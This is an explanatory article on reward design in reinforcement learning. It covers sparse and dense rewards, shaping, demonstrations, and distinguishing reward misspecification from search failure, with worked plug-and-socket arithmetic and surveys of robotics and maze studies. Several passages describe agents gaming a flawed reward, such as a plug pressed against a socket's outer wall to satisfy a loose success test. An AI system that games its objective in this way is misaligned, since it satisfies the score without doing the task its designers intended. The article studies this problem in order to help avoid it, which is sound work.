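# Dense shaping rewards, reward misspecification, and what demonstrations can add

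## Rewards, shaping and demonstrations: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns a task by trial and error, with a numerical score as its only feedback. A designer writes a rule that assigns numbers to events, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as it can. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this is attractive because the designer has to be able to grade solutions but need not know how to produce one, so the agent's skill is not limited to that of a teacher.

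The drawback is that what the agent learns then depends on the scoring rule. An agent can score well under a careless rule without completing the task, and it may never score at all under a strict rule that rewards only complete success. Designers try to avoid both problems by adding rewards for progress (shaping) or by giving the agent recordings of someone doing the task (demonstrations).

### States, actions and returns

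The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, described in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). At each discrete time step, the agent observes a *state*, which describes its situation, and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. For a robot arm, the state might be the latest joint angles and velocities, and the action the voltage on each motor. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each available action in every state, and learning consists of changing the policy. An *episode* is one complete run through the task.

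The quantity an agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that the return at the start of an episode is

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, γ is 0.5 and an episode yields five rewards: −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. The returns are easiest to calculate backwards from the end, because each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return after that. Just before the final reward, the return is 2. One step earlier it is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, then 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, then 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, and at the start of the episode it is −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2. The opening loss of 1 is worth taking because the rewards that follow are worth 3 after discounting. Many learning algorithms rely on this relation between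 one return and the next.

The discount factor γ can change which behavior earns the highest return. In another of the exercises, a robot in a maze receives a reward of +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, with no discounting. After some training the robot is getting out no faster than before, because the return is 1 whether the escape takes ten steps or ten thousand. If γ is set to 0.9, a faster escape earns a higher return, about 0.39 on the tenth step compared with about 0.00003 on the hundredth.

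The last term is the *value function*, the expected return from a given state onwards under a given policy. A state's value can differ from its immediate reward. In a small grid world example from Sutton and Barto, leaving one particular square gives a reward of 10, but under random movement with γ at 0.9 the value of that square is only 8.8. This is because the move out of it puts the agent near the edge of the grid, where it is likely to bump into the boundary and lose a point each time. A good estimate of the value function lets an agent recognise a promising state long before any reward arrives. But the agent has to build that estimate from rewards it has received, which is difficult when there are none.

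### A plug, a socket and two rewards

A robotics task shows most of what can go wrong. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, a 2017 DeepMind paper, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues had a robot arm insert objects into sockets and housings. In the simplest version, the arm holds a plug and must push it to the bottom of a socket fixed on a table. The plug can only enter through the opening. If it is resting against the socket's outside wall, it may be very close to the bottom in a straight line, but the arm still has to lift it, carry it over the opening, line it up and push. In their simulations, the agent observed the joints, the forces on them, and the positions of the plug and socket. It chose new joint velocities about six times a second, and each attempt lasted at most five seconds.

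The *intended objective* is what the designer wants the agent to achieve. The agent trains on a *written reward*, the function that the designer codes, and there are several ways to write one. The simplest gives a fixed amount when the tip of the plug comes within a small tolerance of the socket bottom, and zero otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*, one that stays at zero (or some other constant) except when the task succeeds or fails. The test that triggers it is the *success condition*. The obvious alternative is to give a reward at every step equal to minus the straight-line distance from the plug's tip to the socket bottom. The reward is then higher at five centimetres than at ten, and reaches its maximum of zero at the bottom. This is a *dense reward*, one that varies at nearly every step, usually to signal progress.

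The two formulas differ because a written reward must both define the goal and guide the search. The agent trains towards whatever earns the highest return, and differences in reward are its only evidence about which attempts were better. Roy describes the same two demands, that the agent should learn efficiently and that it should end up behaving as its designers meant, and adds that they often conflict. The insertion reward defines the goal well, because with a tight tolerance hardly anything except insertion earns it, but it gives no guidance before the first success. The distance reward guides the arm from the first step, but only towards closeness, and a plug can be close to the bottom of a socket without being inserted.

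### Why blind search seldom meets a sparse reward

An untrained agent begins by acting almost at random. If the arm had only six possible moves (left, right, forwards, backwards, up, down) and insertion took ten particular moves in order, a random run of ten would succeed about once in sixty million attempts (6¹⁰). At five seconds an attempt, that is more than nine years of continuous trying. In practice, the odds are raised by the many different paths that end in the socket, but lowered because a seven-jointed arm has far more than six possible moves at each moment. Each extra step needed for success multiplies the number of possible sequences. Until an attempt succeeds, every attempt earns zero reward, so the agent has no basis for preferring one to another.

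Delayed rewards make learning harder even when some reward always arrives. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the later a reward comes after an action, the more other decisions lie in between, and the weaker the reward is as evidence about that action. Sutton and Barto describe an example from 2016, when Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to climb in rising air, over flights of two and a half minutes with one decision a second. They first tried the natural approach of rewarding the agent at the end of each flight for the altitude gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground, but it failed to learn. Learning went best with a reward at every step that combined the vertical speed and vertical acceleration of the air around the glider, and the agent then learned to spiral upwards within a few hundred flights.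 This reward does not include altitude, but it is a good stand-in for the goal because fast-rising air carries gliders up.

### Shaping

A reward of that kind is a *shaping reward*, a dense term that a designer adds to the task's own reward, or uses in its place, to speed up learning. *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) traces the inspiration to animal training. In 1943, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two of his students taught a pigeon to bowl by rewarding closer and closer approximations to a swipe at the ball. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the word "shaping" first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals". Robotics and machine learning researchers adopted the word in the 1990s for added reward terms, for example in work on foraging robots and in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and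 Alstrøm, 1998), where an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal.

The meaning of "shaping" changed between Skinner's work and reinforcement learning. Skinner kept raising the standard as the pigeon improved, whereas the added term in reinforcement learning is often fixed before the agent has observed anything, as Laud and DeJong note. Sutton and Barto keep the older sense. A trainer who sees a pigeon earning grain for unwanted behavior can stop rewarding it, but a fixed formula cannot adjust in this way. Adaptive versions do exist, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys shaping signals that come from the agent's own estimates, human feedback and large pretrained models.

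### Two ways for a reward to fail

When a trained agent does the wrong thing, people tend to say that the reward was wrong, which conflates two faults that need different fixes.

*Reward misspecification* is a difference between the written reward and the intended objective that changes which behaviour scores best. Suppose the designer of the insertion reward sets the tolerance at three centimetres, and the socket bottom lies two centimetres from the socket's outer wall. A plug pressed against the outside, level with the bottom, then meets the success condition. It probably gets there sooner than a plug that goes in through the opening, so with discounting it earns the higher return. An agent that learns to press against the wall has learned correctly from the written reward. According to Roy, such mistakes happen because designers check a reward against the situations they can picture, and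 an agent exploring a large environment will reach others.

In a *search failure*, by contrast, the written reward ranks the intended behaviour highest, but the agent never learns it. The tight-tolerance insertion reward fails this way if the arm never finds the opening by chance. The distance reward can fail this way too. Over a long enough episode with mild discounting, inserting the plug earns more than leaving it stuck outside, because the distance drops to zero and stays there. Yet when Vecerik and colleagues tried a simple distance reward, the agent quickly settled on the outside of the socket and never explored around the opening. It had reached a *local optimum*, a behaviour that earns less after any small change, although a quite different behaviour would earn more.

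A misspecified reward and a failed search can produce the same behaviour, such as a robot holding a plug against the side of a socket. To tell them apart, the designer can score the intended behaviour with the written reward and compare the result with the agent's score. If proper insertion scores lower, the reward needs rewriting. If it scores higher, the reward may be sound, and the agent needs a better way to find the higher-scoring behaviour. More exploration or a stronger algorithm can repair a search failure but will tend to make misspecification worse, because a more capable optimiser is more likely to find the flaw. Roy notes that rewards do seem to become harder to specify as algorithms improve.

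### What a demonstration is

A *demonstration* is a recorded performance of the task by a person or another expert. Vecerik and colleagues made theirs by having someone guide a real robot arm through the insertion by hand, while a simulated arm copied its joint positions. Each recording is a list of steps, about 25 for a typical insertion, and each step contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Under the sparse reward, only one step in each recording has any reward. The other steps are still useful because they show a route from an ordinary starting position to the one place where the robot gets a reward.

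Used in that way, a demonstration guides the agent's search. The designer keeps the written reward, and the agent avoids a long period of blind trial and error. In *Learning From Demonstration*, published in the 1990s, Schaal argued that people rarely learn a task from scratch, and investigated using demonstrations to give a reinforcement learner's value function a head start. The agent can still improve on what it was shown, because it is still optimizing the written reward.

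A demonstration can also be evidence of what the designer wanted, which is useful when nobody trusts the written reward or has managed to write one. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour makes sense, and an agent can then train on that function. Both need someone who can already do the task, a requirement that a written reward was supposed to remove.

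The quality of the recording matters much more in this role. If the person guiding the arm hesitates above the socket for a second before pushing down, an agent that receives the insertion reward can discover that the pause gains nothing and drop it. An agent with only the recording cannot easily tell whether the pause was a mistake or part of the technique.

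## What Sutton and Barto advise about designing rewards

The second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook discusses reward design in two places. Section 3.2 gives a rule about what a reward should express. Section 17.4, in the last chapter, mostly covers what to do when an agent with such a reward fails to learn. The book contains exceptions to the rule, and Barto helped run some of the experiments that show where the rule fails.

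### Reward the result, not the method

Sutton and Barto start from the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, over time. An agent will maximise this sum by whatever means it finds, so the designer has to choose a reward that the agent can maximise only by doing what the designer wants. They therefore advise designers to use the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve, not how it should achieve it.

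Sutton and Barto say a chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for taking pieces or controlling the centre, it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss −1 and each capture 0.2. A loss with twelve captures would then score 1.4, more than the 1.2 for a win with one capture.

A designer who knows that captures usually help can still put that knowledge in the initial policy or the initial value function, as Sutton and Barto recommend in a footnote. Sutton returned to the chess example in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, when Patel asked how agents could learn from very distant rewards. Sutton answered that a chess program does learn from captures, but through a value function that predicts the result of the game. If a capture raises the prediction from, say, 0.1 to 0.4, the increase immediately reinforces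 the move. This is *temporal-difference learning*, in which changes in the agent's own predictions serve as feedback between rewards. If captures of that kind tend to lose games, later results lower the prediction and the reinforcement disappears, whereas a fixed reward of 0.2 per capture would stay the same no matter how many games the program lost because of it.

The rule also fits Sutton's wider view of the field, because a reward for captures partly instructs the learner what to do. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sutton distinguishes feedback that instructs the learner from feedback that evaluates an action, and firmly identifies reinforcement learning with the evaluative kind.

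Russell and Norvig give nearly the same advice in their standard textbook on artificial intelligence. They recommend basing a performance measure on what one wants to happen in the environment, not on how one thinks the agent should behave, according to Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Knox and colleagues summarize the shared rule as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

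### When the agent never finds the reward

Section 17.4 begins with the difficulty of stating the goal. If the task is to win a game or raise a score, the designer can usually reward exactly that. But a household robot has to do many things skilfully, and there is no obvious way to measure how well it does them. Sutton and Barto also warn that agents can find unexpected ways to collect reward, some of them dangerous.

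Even when the goal is simple, rewards may be so sparse that the agent has nothing to learn from, which Marvin Minsky called the "plateau problem" in 1961. Sutton and Barto write that, in practice, designers often choose rewards by informal trial and error. If the agent learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing, the designers adjust the reward and run the training again. They judge each attempt by the same criteria they are trying to turn into a reward, so they rely on recognising good behaviour that they have not managed to define.

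The tempting remedy for rare rewards is to add more of them, for reaching subgoals along the way. Sutton and Barto warn that these well-meant additions can lead to very different behaviour, and that the agent may never achieve the overall goal at all. They prefer to leave the reward alone and give the agent a first guess at the value function:

v̂(s, w) = wᵀx(s) + v₀(s)

Here x(s) is a list of numbers describing the state s. For the robot arm, these might be the height of the plug, its sideways distance from the opening and the force on its tip. The list w has one weight for each number, and wᵀx(s) is the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The last term, v₀(s), is the designer's guess at the value of the state. All the weights start at zero, so the agent's estimate v̂ equals the guess at first. Training then changes the weights in the usual way, and the weighted sum becomes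 a correction to the guess.

The plug-and-socket example shows why this is safer than a subgoal reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 for full insertion and zero otherwise, γ is 0.9, and the designer guesses values from straight-line distance. A plug resting against the outside of the socket is ten moves from success, so its true value is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. But it looks only two moves away, so the designer assigns it a value of 0.9.

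The bad guess will draw the agent to the wall, much as a distance reward would. But every step there gives a reward of zero and leaves the agent where it was, so the learning rule lowers the estimate from 0.9 toward 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The estimate keeps falling while the agent stays, until moving away looks better. A distance reward would stay the same however many times the agent visited.

The correction works only if the features x(s) distinguish a plug outside the wall from a plug inside the socket. Otherwise, no set of weights can lower one value without lowering the other. Sutton and Barto also caution that an initial guess will not always speed up learning. A guess that is too low around the opening, for instance, could keep the agent away from it. They add in their notes that Wiewiora proved in 2003 that potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged, is equivalent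 to this method.

Sutton still thinks built-in knowledge is welcome as long as learning can revise it. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict, but that in his experience researchers who favor prior knowledge have tended to neglect learning.

### Staged tasks, experts and automated search

Sutton and Barto call Skinner's kind of shaping, with its rising standard, particularly effective against sparse rewards. They reason that rewards are rare partly because the agent's policy is poor. For the insertion task, the designer could start with a socket so wide that even an untrained agent succeeds fairly often, and gradually narrow it. An agent that has mastered the wide socket will reach the bottom of a slightly narrower one often enough to keep learning. Since the last stage uses the original reward, the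 agent also has a chance to unlearn any bad habits from the earlier stages.

If nobody knows what the rewards should be but somebody can already do the task, Sutton and Barto suggest imitation learning or inverse reinforcement learning. They want to leave open the possibility that the agent will eventually outperform the expert.

Sutton and Barto's last suggestion is to automate the designer's trial and error. A program trains an agent on each of a set of candidate rewards for some number of steps and scores the results with a separate "high-level" function that encodes the designer's true goal. It looks for the candidate whose agent scores best. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) develops a version that gradually improves the reward during a single agent's lifetime.

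Sutton and Barto compare this search to evolution. An animal cannot observe its own evolutionary fitness or directly assess the nutritional value of most foods. Animals instead evolved a liking for certain tastes that correlated with good nutrition in their ancestors' environments. This liking can be harmful in a different environment, but it spares the animal from discovering a healthy diet by experiment.

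### The rule and the book's own examples

It would be easy to read Section 3.2 as an argument for sparse rewards. Yet one of its examples is a walking robot that receives a reward at every step in proportion to its forward motion. This is a dense reward that obeys the rule, because the rewards add up to the distance covered, and the robot is free to move its legs however it likes. The distance reward in the insertion task is different because nobody wants a plug to be near the bottom of a socket for its own sake. (If the designer of the walking robot cares about the gait, and would be unhappy with a robot that crawls or hops, then forward motion is only a stand-in too.)

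A sparse reward can also leave out part of the goal. The maze robot earned +1 for escaping, with no discounting, so it gained nothing by escaping faster. Its designer had followed Section 3.2's advice to reward the result without hinting at the method, but had left speed out of the result. Section 3.2 also gives a better reward of −1 for every step before the escape, which makes the total reward higher when the robot escapes sooner.

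The simulated glider is harder to reconcile with the rule. Reddy and colleagues wanted it to gain altitude, but it failed to learn from a reward for altitude. It succeeded with a reward for rising air, and that reward includes knowledge about how to climb.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Sutton and Barto offer an explanation for cases like the glider in Section 17.4. Because an agent has limited time, information and computing power, it may be unable to achieve the designer's goal whatever its reward is. Pursuing a different goal may then bring it closer to the designer's. They conclude that an agent's goal should not always be the same as its designer's, drawing partly on *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009).

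In one of that paper's experiments, the agent moves around a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four connected rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water. These locations stay fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps but differ from one lifetime to the next. The designer wants the agent to eat as often as possible, and drinking doesn't count toward that goal. But the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again, so to eat often it has to keep travelling between the two corners.

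Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards. Each consisted of four numbers, one for every combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty. They trained agents on each reward with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of every action in every state, and measured how often the agents ate. The obvious reward, a positive number for having just eaten and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best one was less obvious:

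| Agent's condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Hungry, thirsty | −0.05 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, because a meal satisfies it for only one step, so the most important difference is the 0.04 between the last two rows, which acts as a small penalty for thirst. Every reward that outperformed the best purely meal-based reward included such a penalty. In effect, the penalty rewarded agents for a subgoal, which Sutton and Barto tell the designer of a chess program not to do, and the agents ate more as a result. It probably helped by encouraging drinking from the start, whereas an agent rewarded only for meals has to learn from those meals that drinking makes eating possible.

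The same experiment supports the warning about subgoals. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties in a narrow range around that value beat the meal-based rewards. Some of the other rewards made quenching thirst so valuable that the agents were thirsty far less often but did not eat enough.

Singh and colleagues did not test the remedy in the footnote to Section 3.2, which here would mean starting the agent with higher value estimates for states where it is not thirsty. This might have helped, because the starting estimates clearly mattered. The researchers suspect that the obvious reward did so badly because it was never negative. All the estimates began near zero, so a small penalty for everything except eating makes the actions an agent has already tried look worse than those it has not, and pushes it to explore.

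*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) examines how the advantage depends on the agent's limits. The agent hunts worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, planning a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is too far away to appear in any plan, all actions look equally good and the agent moves at random. Sorg and colleagues gave the agent a bonus for actions it had not recently taken in its current situation, which made its search more systematic, and tuned the reward separately for each planning depth. At intermediate depths the bonus helped greatly, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. At a depth of eight, where the agent can plan a route to the worm from anywhere, the bonus made no difference because the designer's own reward already led to the best possible behaviour.

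In another version, the agent could plan without limit but could see a worm only when it was on the same square. With the designer's reward, it ate about 9 worms per million steps, compared with about 6,000 for random movement. With the bonus it ate about 74,500, and an agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate about 115,300. An initial value guess could hardly have replaced the bonus here, because training gradually overwrites the guess and this agent needs a reason to keep searching for as long as it runs.

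These results qualify the rule in Section 3.2 but do not overturn it. In both papers, the designer's goal is still a plain count of meals or worms, regardless of method, and training rewards are judged by that count. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues distinguish the reward function that evaluates the agent's behaviour from the one that guides it. The rule always applies to the evaluating reward. It is also a good default for the guiding reward, but a designer can reasonably abandon it when the agent is too limited to learn from the goal alone.

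Many practical agents are that limited, so the exception applies often. But Singh and colleagues had an exact measure of success and could test thousands of rewards against it. A designer who adds a thirst penalty by intuition could easily miss the narrow range in which it helps.

### Goals without a measure of success

For many tasks no such measure exists. Knox and colleagues complain that Sutton and Barto devote "merely 4 paragraphs" to designing rewards for such tasks. The complaint is fair, even though Section 17.4 alone runs to a dozen paragraphs. Most of those are about speeding up learning, or about getting a reward from an expert or an automated search, and the search itself needs a measure of success.

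In a small example from the textbook, a robot collects empty drink cans, earning 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. One rescue is therefore as bad as losing three cans. That is fine for an exercise, but Sutton and Barto do not discuss how a designer would choose three rather than thirty. Designing a reward for a self-driving car requires many such judgements, including how to weigh progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel and passenger comfort.

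Knox and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that at least 13 went against Sutton and Barto's advice by rewarding a way of driving. One paper's reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the true reward and any shaping reward as separate functions and reporting the agent's return under each, so that readers can see whether the agent has improved at the task or only at collecting the shaping reward.

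In IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, Barto has since repeated the warning that designers must specify rewards carefully, or the system may come up with something unexpected and possibly problematic. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest a different approach, in which a neural network could produce the reward by selecting and combining measurements from the world to suit a user's request. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. For someone learning Spanish, it might use exam results. The user's reports of satisfaction would then correct the network over time.

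This proposal has the same two levels as the automated search in Section 17.4, with the user's satisfaction as the high-level score, and nobody has to get the reward right in advance. Silver and Sutton only sketch the idea and report no experiment. Walking more is a way of getting fit, so a reward for steps already departs from the rule in Section 3.2, and an agent could raise the step count without improving the user's health. The high-level score is the weak point, because it corrects the reward only if the user notices that their health hasn't improved and becomes less satisfied.

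## Why an agent rewarded for distance to the goal can stop short of it

When a wall blocks the direct path to a nearby goal, as it does for the plug outside the socket, the agent may first have to move away from the goal. An agent rewarded for closeness then loses reward as soon as it starts moving in the right direction.

### The detour in centimetres

In a cross-section of the socket, measured in centimetres, the goal is the socket bottom at (0, 0), and the opening is directly above it at (0, 5). The tip of the plug rests against the outside of the wall at (2, 0), and the arm can move it one centimetre per step. The tip is 2 cm from the goal in a straight line, but the shortest route around the wall goes up 5, across 2 and down 5, which takes 12 steps.

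Suppose the reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance after the move. An arm that stays at the wall pays 2 per step. An arm that takes the detour pays more than that for most of the way:

| Steps taken | Tip on the detour | Distance to goal | Detour's total cost | Cost of waiting instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (2, 5) | 5.4 | 18.5 | 10 |
| 7 | (0, 5) | 5.0 | 28.6 | 14 |
| 10 | (0, 2) | 2.0 | 37.6 | 20 |
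| 12 | (0, 0) | 0 | 38.6 | 24 |
| 20 | (0, 0) | 0 | 38.6 | 40 |

When the plug reaches the bottom, the detour's return is still 14.6 lower than the return from waiting. The gap then shrinks by 2 per step, because the waiting plug keeps receiving a penalty and the inserted one does not. Waiting therefore has the higher return in episodes of under 20 steps, and the detour does in longer ones.

Discounting has a similar effect to a short episode, because the detour earns less reward than waiting at first and more only later. With γ at 0.9, waiting forever has a return of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, while the detour's return is about −24.5. The detour has the higher return only when γ is above about 0.93.

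The same reward can produce either fault. If episodes are short or γ is 0.9, the reward is misspecified, and staying at the wall maximizes the agent's return.

In an undiscounted episode of 100 steps, the total penalty is 200 for waiting and still 38.6 for the detour, so insertion scores far higher. But an agent at the wall can't discover this by trying small movements. If it raises the plug by a centimetre and holds it there, the penalty per step rises from 2 to 2.24, and raising the plug further increases it more. The distance doesn't drop below 2 until the eleventh step of the detour. An agent that stays at the wall in this case has failed to search, and the designer has no reason to change which behaviour scores best.

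A common repair is to add a bonus for success. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) concerns a simulated robot arm that has to reach around pillars. The arm's base reward is minus the distance to the goal, and it gets a one-time bonus on arrival, partly to offset the extra penalty from detours. In the socket example with γ at 0.9, a bonus on the twelfth step would be discounted to 0.9¹¹, or 31%, of its size, and it would have to be larger than about 14.3 to make insertion the better choice. A bonus that large corrects the misspecification but does little to help the search, because the agent receives it only after finding the way in.

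### The two-phase reward for the socket

When Vecerik and colleagues saw their agent settle on the outside of the socket, its episodes were at most about 30 steps long. On the example's numbers, that would be enough for the detour to win if discounting was mild, so the stall was probably a search failure. (Their real distances and step sizes were different, so this is only a rough guide.)

They then wrote a more elaborate reward that splits the task into reaching the opening and pushing the plug in. While the plug is still reaching, its cost is

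distance from tip to opening + distance from opening to bottom

and once it is inserting, the cost is simply the distance from the tip to the bottom. A logarithm then converts the cost into a reward between −1 and 0. The second distance in the reaching phase is a constant, and they include it so that the reward keeps rising throughout an insertion instead of dropping when the phase changes.

The formula also uses distance to determine which phase the plug is in, which is the difficult part. The plug counts as reaching if its tip is further from the bottom than the opening, and the designer can weight sideways and vertical distances differently. With equal weights, the tip at (2, 0) is 2 cm from the bottom, well under the 5 cm limit. It would therefore count as inserting, with a penalty of 2, and the agent would stall again.

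If this test counts a sideways centimetre three times as much as a vertical one, the same tip is 6 away and the reaching phase applies. Its cost is then 5.4 + 5 = 10.4. The cost falls with every step of the detour, reaching 7 when the tip is level with the opening, 5 at the opening and 0 at the bottom.

Vecerik and colleagues warn that the weights must be tuned very carefully for the agent to learn the real task, and that the two phases must be delicately balanced. With the tuned reward, even agents without demonstrations could solve all four of their simulated insertion tasks. But the designers had to work out the route themselves and write it into the reward, which Sutton and Barto advise against.

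### Failure on an open table

A distance reward can fail even when no walls block the way. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated seven-jointed arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target on a table, hitting a puck so it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it at a target, often in the air. The positions of the object and the target changed between episodes.

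Their sparse reward was −1 at every step until the object was within a set tolerance of the target, and 0 once it was there. The ordinary learning algorithm could not solve any of the tasks with this reward. They then added *hindsight relabelling*. After each episode, the algorithm stores the experience twice, once with the real target and once with the object's final position as the target. A push that misses by 20 cm becomes a successful example of pushing a box to the place where it stopped. Because the policy receives the target as an input, it can gradually learn from many such accidental successes to reach the targets it is given. With relabelling, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly.

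Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with

r = λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ

where g is the target and s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the step. With λ at 0 this is a penalty for distance, and with λ at 1 it is a reward for progress. The power p allows the distance to be squared. They also tried rescaling the distances, capping large ones, and adding a term to draw the gripper towards the object. None of these rewards led to success on any task, with or without relabelling.

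One of two suggested reasons is that the shaped reward differs greatly from the success condition, which depends only on where the object is at the end. Suppose a box must finish within 7 cm of the target in a 50-step episode. If the arm quickly pushes the box to 8 cm away and leaves it there, the distances at each step add up to about 400 cm. If the arm leaves the box 30 cm away for 20 steps and then puts it exactly on the target, they add up to 600 cm. The failed attempt gets the higher return because its total distance is smaller.

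The other reason is that a distance reward penalizes clumsy attempts. Suppose the box is 10 cm from the target and an untrained arm knocks it 5 cm in a random direction. The knock raises the squared distance from 100 to an average of 100 + 25 = 125. The arm therefore scores better on average by leaving the box alone, and in some of the experiments it learned not to touch the box. The sparse reward doesn't discourage attempts in this way, because a bad push scores no worse than doing nothing.

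Some agents do learn from a distance reward. In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) used minus the distance as the reward, together with relabelling, on two simpler simulated tasks. In one, a two-jointed arm had to place its tip on a target, and in the other it had to flick a spinner so that the spinner's tip pointed at a target. Their agents learned from this reward, but ended with lower success rates than agents trained on the sparse rewards. It probably helped that a small arm moving in a plane has fewer ways to make things worse.

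### Mazes and paired attempts

The socket example combined two problems. The detour can lose more reward than it gains, and the route is hard to find. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) mostly used a reward that removes the first problem. Their agent received its reward at the end of the episode, which was 1 if it was at the goal and minus its final distance from the goal if not. Moving away from the goal during the episode didn't reduce this reward, so reaching the goal always scored highest.

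Agents trained on this reward still never reached the goal in any of five runs in each of two mazes. In the first maze, a point moving in two dimensions kept going into a corridor that ended near the goal and stayed there. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant had to travel around a U-shaped wall. Hindsight relabelling with a sparse reward did only a little better, reaching the goal in one of five runs in the first maze and three of five in the second, where it never became reliable.

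Their remedy, *Sibling Rivalry*, runs the same policy twice from the same start towards the same goal. Each attempt then treats the other's final position as a place to avoid. An attempt that reaches the goal still earns 1, and any other attempt earns

min(0, distance to the other attempt's end − distance to the goal)

If both attempts to insert the plug end at the wall, 2 cm from the goal, the distance between them is zero and each earns −2. If one ends at the wall and the other ends 4 cm higher, at (2, 4), the higher one earns 4 − 4.47 = −0.47. It would have earned −4.47 under the plain distance reward, much worse than the −2 for staying at the wall. The attempt that ended at the wall now earns 0, which would encourage the agent to keep stopping there, so the algorithm usually leaves the closer attempt out of the update unless it reached the goal or the two attempts ended close together.

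With this change the agent found the goal in all five runs in both mazes. As the policy improves, both attempts tend to succeed and the reward turns back into the sparse one. A setting controls how close together the two attempts must end for the algorithm to learn from both, and it matters most where straight-line distance is most misleading. In the longest U-shaped corridor that Trott and colleagues tried, almost every position was further from the goal than the dead end was, and only a carefully chosen setting worked. The designer must also be able to restart the task from the same position at will.

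Trott and colleagues found that agents also avoided clumsy attempts in two other tasks, as they had on the open table. In one, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and had to switch some on to match a picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels. If the picture has ten pixels on, a random first switch is wrong 159 times out of 169, so the agent soon learned not to switch anything. In the other, a building task in the video game Minecraft, an agent rewarded for having fewer wrong blocks stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. With Sibling Rivalry, agents learned both tasks.

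### A USB plug with a clear way in

Comparisons on real hardware are less one-sided. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to insert electrical connectors, including a USB plug. Their dense reward used the distance to the target and the vertical force on the plug. Their sparse reward was 1 when the plug made electrical contact and 0 otherwise.

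In 25 test insertions, the policy trained on the dense reward succeeded 7 times. The sparse reward led to 11 successes with one learning algorithm and 4 with another. Schoettler and colleagues judge that sparse rewards led to substantially better final performance, and suggest that the more complicated dense reward gave the policy competing goals. But the sparse reward did better with only one of the two algorithms, and a difference of four successes in 25 is weak evidence.

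The arm started 5 cm above the socket, so a straight path led into it. A simple hand-written controller that steered towards the target inserted the USB plug every time when it had the socket's exact position, and 60% of the time when the position was off by a millimetre. The learning algorithm, trained with the dense reward to add corrections to this controller, succeeded in every test with the exact position and in 84% with the error. Distance works well as a reward when nothing blocks the path, and the remaining difficulty here was alignment and friction.

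Schoettler and colleagues did see a version of the stall when they used camera pictures. The reward was minus the pixel-by-pixel difference between the current picture and a picture of the inserted plug. The arm sometimes learned to lower the plug in front of the socket or behind it, which looked similar to the camera even though the plug was not inserted.

### Measuring along the route

More recent work often keeps the dense reward but measures distance along the shortest route instead of in a straight line. In the socket example, this distance is 12 at the wall and falls by one with each step of the detour. Waiting then incurs a penalty of 12 per step, while the whole detour incurs a total of 66. Every step of the detour, including the first, has a smaller penalty than waiting, so setting off is better for any episode length and any γ.

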